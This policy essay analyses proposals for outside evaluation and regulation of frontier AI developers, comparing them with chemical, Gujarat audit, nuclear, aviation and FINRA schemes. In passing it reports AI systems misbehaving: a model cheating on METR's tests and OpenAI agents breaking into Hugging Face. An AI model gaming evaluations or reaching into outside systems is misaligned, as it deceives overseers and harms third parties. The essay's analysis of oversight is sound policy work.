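A bill that Anthropic was privately circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, looked weaker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. That wording may have been an honest mistake, but the bill's unlicensed evaluators also differed greatly from those in June's essay, which had described private firms that the government would authorise and inspect.

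### Objections to stronger laws

Binding tests could protect the companies that are already ahead, so Andrew Ferguson's worry about "moat-digging" applies here too. Staff costs of $10 million would be negligible for Anthropic but 2% of revenue for a developer that has just reached $500 million. Waiting for a test is also harder for a newcomer with no older model to sell in the meantime. Revenue thresholds address part of this problem by exempting small companies, but they don't help the fourth or fifth largest developer, the most likely source of serious competition for the leaders.

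Standards may also come too early. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, says the open wording of SB 53 is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best rules. Amodei's account of wasted compliance work supports this view. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but points to what happened when the companies wrote them. She prefers a scheme by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which the government decides what results it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop the methods. Competition could reward the most lenient evaluator, so the scheme depends heavily on licensing, which Anthropic's leaked bill left out.

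The most serious objection, after June, is that a government could misuse the power to block a model. An administration could delay a model from a company it dislikes, or demand changes unrelated to safety. Amodei wants to limit the power to the four named dangers and add protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The leaked bill's requirement to convince a court would offer some of that protection.

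But requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe could make the power almost useless, because a government with evidence as inconclusive as Anthropic's was about Claude Opus 4 would probably fail to provide it. A lower standard, such as an unreasonable risk confirmed by a licensed evaluator, would let the government act on uncertain evidence and still give the company a specific finding to challenge in court.

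## What other industries show about self-regulation and outside audits

Licensed evaluators would be new to AI, but other industries have used voluntary safety codes and outside checks for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. The most useful records come from American chemical makers, pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, the American nuclear industry's inspections of its own plants, and safety approvals that aviation officials delegated to Boeing. Five conditions affect how well these schemes work, and frontier AI lacks most of them.

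| | Measurable harm | Agreed standards | Shared liability | A regulator behind the scheme | Slow product cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Yes: toxic emissions | For procedures, not results | No, only a shared reputation | No | Yes |
| Gujarat | Yes: emissions | Yes: legal limits | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Partly: serious accidents are rare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aviation | Partly: crashes are rare | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
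| Frontier AI | Partly: incidents, but no catastrophe so far | No | No | Partly: the laws are new and mostly weak | No |

### Chemicals: a programme without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the whole chemical industry suffered, and the share who viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

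The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes listed required actions but set no targets for cutting pollution. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy the waste-reduction rule by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper. Companies assessed themselves each year, and no outsider had to verify the results. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

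AI developers likewise set their own thresholds and usually judge their own compliance. A company can remain a signatory of the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework.

King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than non-members. They used emissions reports that American factories had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for a plant of its size in the same industry.

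Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. The yearly gap in improvement was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation, and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look more polluting at the start.

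The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, which would have made the programme look like a success without a comparison group. But after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. Lenox later said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

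Poor performers had reasons to join. After an accident, a member could say it had followed accepted practice, and outsiders struggled to tell good members from bad ones because all claimed to meet the same standard. Suppose membership costs $1 million a year and halves a company's expected losses from lawsuits and bad publicity. A clean company that expects to lose $1 million would save only $500,000 and stay out, while a dirty company that expects to lose $10 million would save $5 million and join. If members also had to spend $6 million on cutting pollution or face expulsion, the dirty company could no longer profit from joining just for the protection.

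Large companies with well-known names also joined more often, because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. This is closer to what has happened in AI, where the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments later scored higher than those that followed. There is no clear sign yet that the most careless developers are the most eager to sign. That could change if signing starts to protect companies in court or help them win government contracts.

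Researchers couldn't repeat this study for AI today because there are only about a dozen frontier developers, and no public record counts dangerous behaviour by each company's models in the same way. California plans to publish yearly incident figures, but they will be anonymous, so they won't show whether companies that made more promises had fewer incidents.

By 2002 the chemical industry had made Responsible Care stricter, replacing the old codes and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. He thinks successful schemes need outside pressure to discipline members, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules. AI developers already have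 forums, but so did the chemical makers, who held thousands of meetings a year while Responsible Care was failing to speed up their progress.

### Gujarat: changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside verification can fail too, especially when a company hires its own inspector. Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

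The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones.

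| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the auditor | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which measured 20% of the readings again without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

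Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant. When the engineering colleges took their own measurements, 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. Auditors had put 73% of plants just below it, where a reading would pass without looking suspiciously low.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants covered by the new rules. So the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

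Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the plants that polluted most. The auditors could not punish plants, but the regulator could. In the year before the experiment, it had cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and cut off the utilities of about a tenth. It reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which probably explains why the worst polluters improved most.

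The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little if nobody had checked the auditors' work, because a plant could still have bribed whichever auditor it got.

Wealthier countries have had similar problems. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues' review of auditing in other fields. Andersen risked losing both fees if it displeased Enron. Accenture, which will place evaluators inside Anthropic, is mainly a consulting firm, so it could face a similar conflict if it also does other work for Anthropic.

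AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat did. METR refuses their money, which removes one source of pressure, but a developer can still decide whether to invite METR back. Even under a rule like the one in Illinois, which says an audit fee can't depend on the result, an auditor chosen by the company still hopes for next year's contract.

In an AI version of the experiment, developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign evaluators at random and pay them from it. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests. At Wilson's estimate of $235,000 for a set of pre-release tests, the repeats would cost about $47,000. Random assignment would be harder to arrange, because few groups are qualified and developers worry about evaluators who also work for rivals.

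A bigger obstacle is that AI has no equivalent of a standard pollution reading. Two honest technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar results. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating. If two AI evaluators got very different results, it would be hard to tell whether either had been dishonest. Brundage and colleagues add that AI evaluators use different scoring rules and assumptions about threats, and often don't specify what would count as a pass.

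Surprise checks would work better on simple controls, such as whether a filter is switched on. An outsider who checked a random sample of Anthropic's traffic every month might have noticed much sooner that its filters were off for contractors.

### Nuclear power: inspections by the industry itself

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who can recognise bad habits that an outsider might miss. The operators shared a strong interest in safety, since another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

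The institute can't shut down a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, can. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of the institute, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox write that the institute had twice given the commission its own assessment of a plant. The commission then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

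Insurance adds to the pressure, because the mutual company that insures the plants considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums. A bad inspection can therefore cost an operator money even if the regulator does nothing. American law also requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. If six AI developers had to split damage above a certain amount equally, and one caused $12 billion of it, each would owe $2 billion, so the other five would have a good reason to care how that company tested its models.

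Rees concluded that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. His evidence is weaker than that from Gujarat because no comparable group of American plants was outside the scheme. The regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so the institute's effect is hard to separate from the regulator's.

Elon Musk suggested something similar for AI in September 2026, when he called for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies to let rivals test their models before release (Rubio-Licht 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Rivals' staff would have the skills to do this. Frontier AI also has few companies, as nuclear power did, and one developer's accident can cause trouble for the rest. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the whole industry.

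But the nuclear operators were electricity companies that faced little competition because governments regulated their markets. An AI developer that finds a serious flaw in a rival's model could gain customers by delaying the rival's launch. Two developers that expect to inspect each other repeatedly might instead tacitly agree to be lenient. Inspectors would also see unreleased products, which the companies have tried hard to keep secret even from non-profits.

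Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the licensing regulator. A Commerce Department order took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, but a bad report from a rival would not reliably lead to another.

Insurance could eventually fill part of this gap. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that insurers have no trusted outside assessment to use in pricing catastrophic AI risks. They want Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would license independent organisations to provide such assessments. Insurers would still have few past losses from which to estimate future ones, so early premiums might depend more on guesswork than on a developer's safety record.

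### Aviation: when Boeing approved its own work

Before an airliner can carry passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve its design. The agency has long let some of the manufacturer's employees do part of this work on its behalf. They know the aircraft well, and the government struggles to pay enough to hire and keep people with the same expertise. These employees have a conflict of interest, because they represent the regulator but depend on the manufacturer for their salaries and careers.

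Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. According to Brundage and colleagues, the FAA had by then delegated so much certification work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. An internal investigation described "an environment of mistrust". Managers who put the company's schedule first often overruled technical experts.

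Congress responded in 2020 with a law that limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and gave whistleblowers more protection. The law still allowed the regulator to delegate approval work to manufacturers' employees. Such delegation does not always fail, since these employees have helped to approve aircraft for decades and commercial aviation in rich countries remains exceptionally safe. But the regulator needs enough expertise of its own to notice when they are wrong.

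AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had, because in the United States they generally don't need a regulator's approval to release a model. Employees who test their own company's models face much the same conflict as Boeing's representatives, though the company can still act on their concerns, as OpenAI apparently did when it halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

No frontier developer appears to have published a survey like Boeing's. METR's evaluators at Anthropic could run one anonymously at very little cost, asking staff whether they feel pressure to reach a particular test result and whether they would be afraid to report a problem. If many said yes, outsiders would know which results to check first, though the answers wouldn't prove that any test was wrong.

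The American government would also need much more expertise before it could supervise developers the way the FAA is supposed to supervise Boeing. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the head of CAISI, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice because he had once worked for Anthropic. If previous work for a developer disqualifies people, the centre will struggle to find a leader who understands frontier models well.

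Aircraft are easier to withdraw than AI models that people can download. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide after its second crash. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. That makes approval before release more valuable for downloadable models, even if the tests are less reliable than those for aircraft.

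### A standards body modelled on Wall Street's

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, is a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

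Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggests a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The industry would provide most of the funding, which would have to be enough to hire excellent researchers and run large tests.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model that scored high enough as a frontier model, wherever it came from. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually keep some secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. If the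 danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped the watchdog could be working before the end of the year. In September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing how to create one, according to Rubio-Licht.

The Gujarat experiment supports two improvements the proposal would make. Developers would pay into a common budget instead of hiring their own testers, and a bad result would eventually have consequences. Federal supervision might also make a coordinated slowdown easier to defend under antitrust law, which limits the penalties an ordinary trade association can impose on its members.

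The idea had support from across the industry. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". Even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control of frontier AI. The support may have been wide partly because the first stage is voluntary and would place little burden on the companies.

FINRA has a mixed record. Kahn cites its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who said its fines were too low and that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. A consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokers who fund it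 over the investors it should protect.

An AI body could depend even more on its largest members. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so few of them could damage its budget by leaving. If six AI developers shared the cost equally, each would provide about 17% of the budget, and during the voluntary stage any of them could leave after a bad result. A compulsory levy would solve that problem. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety research organisation, accepts the practical case for starting voluntarily but wants a precise plan for making the scheme compulsory. He also wants independent auditors to check whether companies meet the body's standards.

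Brokers are also easier to supervise in other ways. A customer who loses money through bad advice can complain, and FINRA can compare the broker's conduct with detailed rules. A model that could help with a biological weapon may draw no complaints until it is too late, and there is no agreed test for how much help is too much. The proposed body would have to develop its standards while using them to judge models.

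It would also have to work quickly. Anthropic released new versions of Claude Fable in June, September and November 2026, about 10 to 12 weeks apart. A 30-day review would take up roughly 40% of the time between releases. Developers could work on the next model in the meantime, but the reviewers would soon have to start again. In aviation, certification takes months at least, but the same aircraft then stays in service for decades.

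Legal authority may be another difficulty because, according to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit power to delegate work to this kind of body and supervise it. Bloomberg reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a plan in which the SEC would oversee the AI body too. The SEC knows a great deal about supervising a private regulator, but it has no special expertise in biological weapons or AI systems that evade human control. It could struggle to judge the body's tests without help from other agencies.

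### Evaluators as bank examiners

Anthropic also draws on finance when it compares METR's team to resident bank examiners. According to Infobae, the company argues that such examiners find risks before they affect the public. Both METR's team and bank examiners can follow a problem for months and see documents that companies would never publish. Having resident examiners suits AI better than a yearly audit, since a developer may release several models between audits.

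The comparison is weaker on experience and number of staff. Jacob Krell, who thinks six evaluators are too few, told Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of established procedure. METR is working out its procedures as it goes. Rotation helps stop examiners from becoming too friendly with the people they supervise. METR could rotate its staff too, but it has few people to spare, and each replacement would need time to learn how Anthropic works.

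Anthropic says an outside evaluator needs expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. Its list doesn't include the authority to make a company fix what the evaluator finds. In Rubio-Licht's article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, says outside testers can't change what companies do unless someone also requires the companies to correct the faults.

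METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its reports, while theirs are normally confidential. Customers, investors and rival developers can therefore react to a bad report even if no regulator does.

Publication could also lead to legal penalties. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge each company. METR sees much more of what happens inside Anthropic than California's Attorney General does, but it can't impose penalties. If METR published evidence that Anthropic had broken its compliance framework or misled the public about a catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could investigate and sue for fines under SB 53, though the fines are small.
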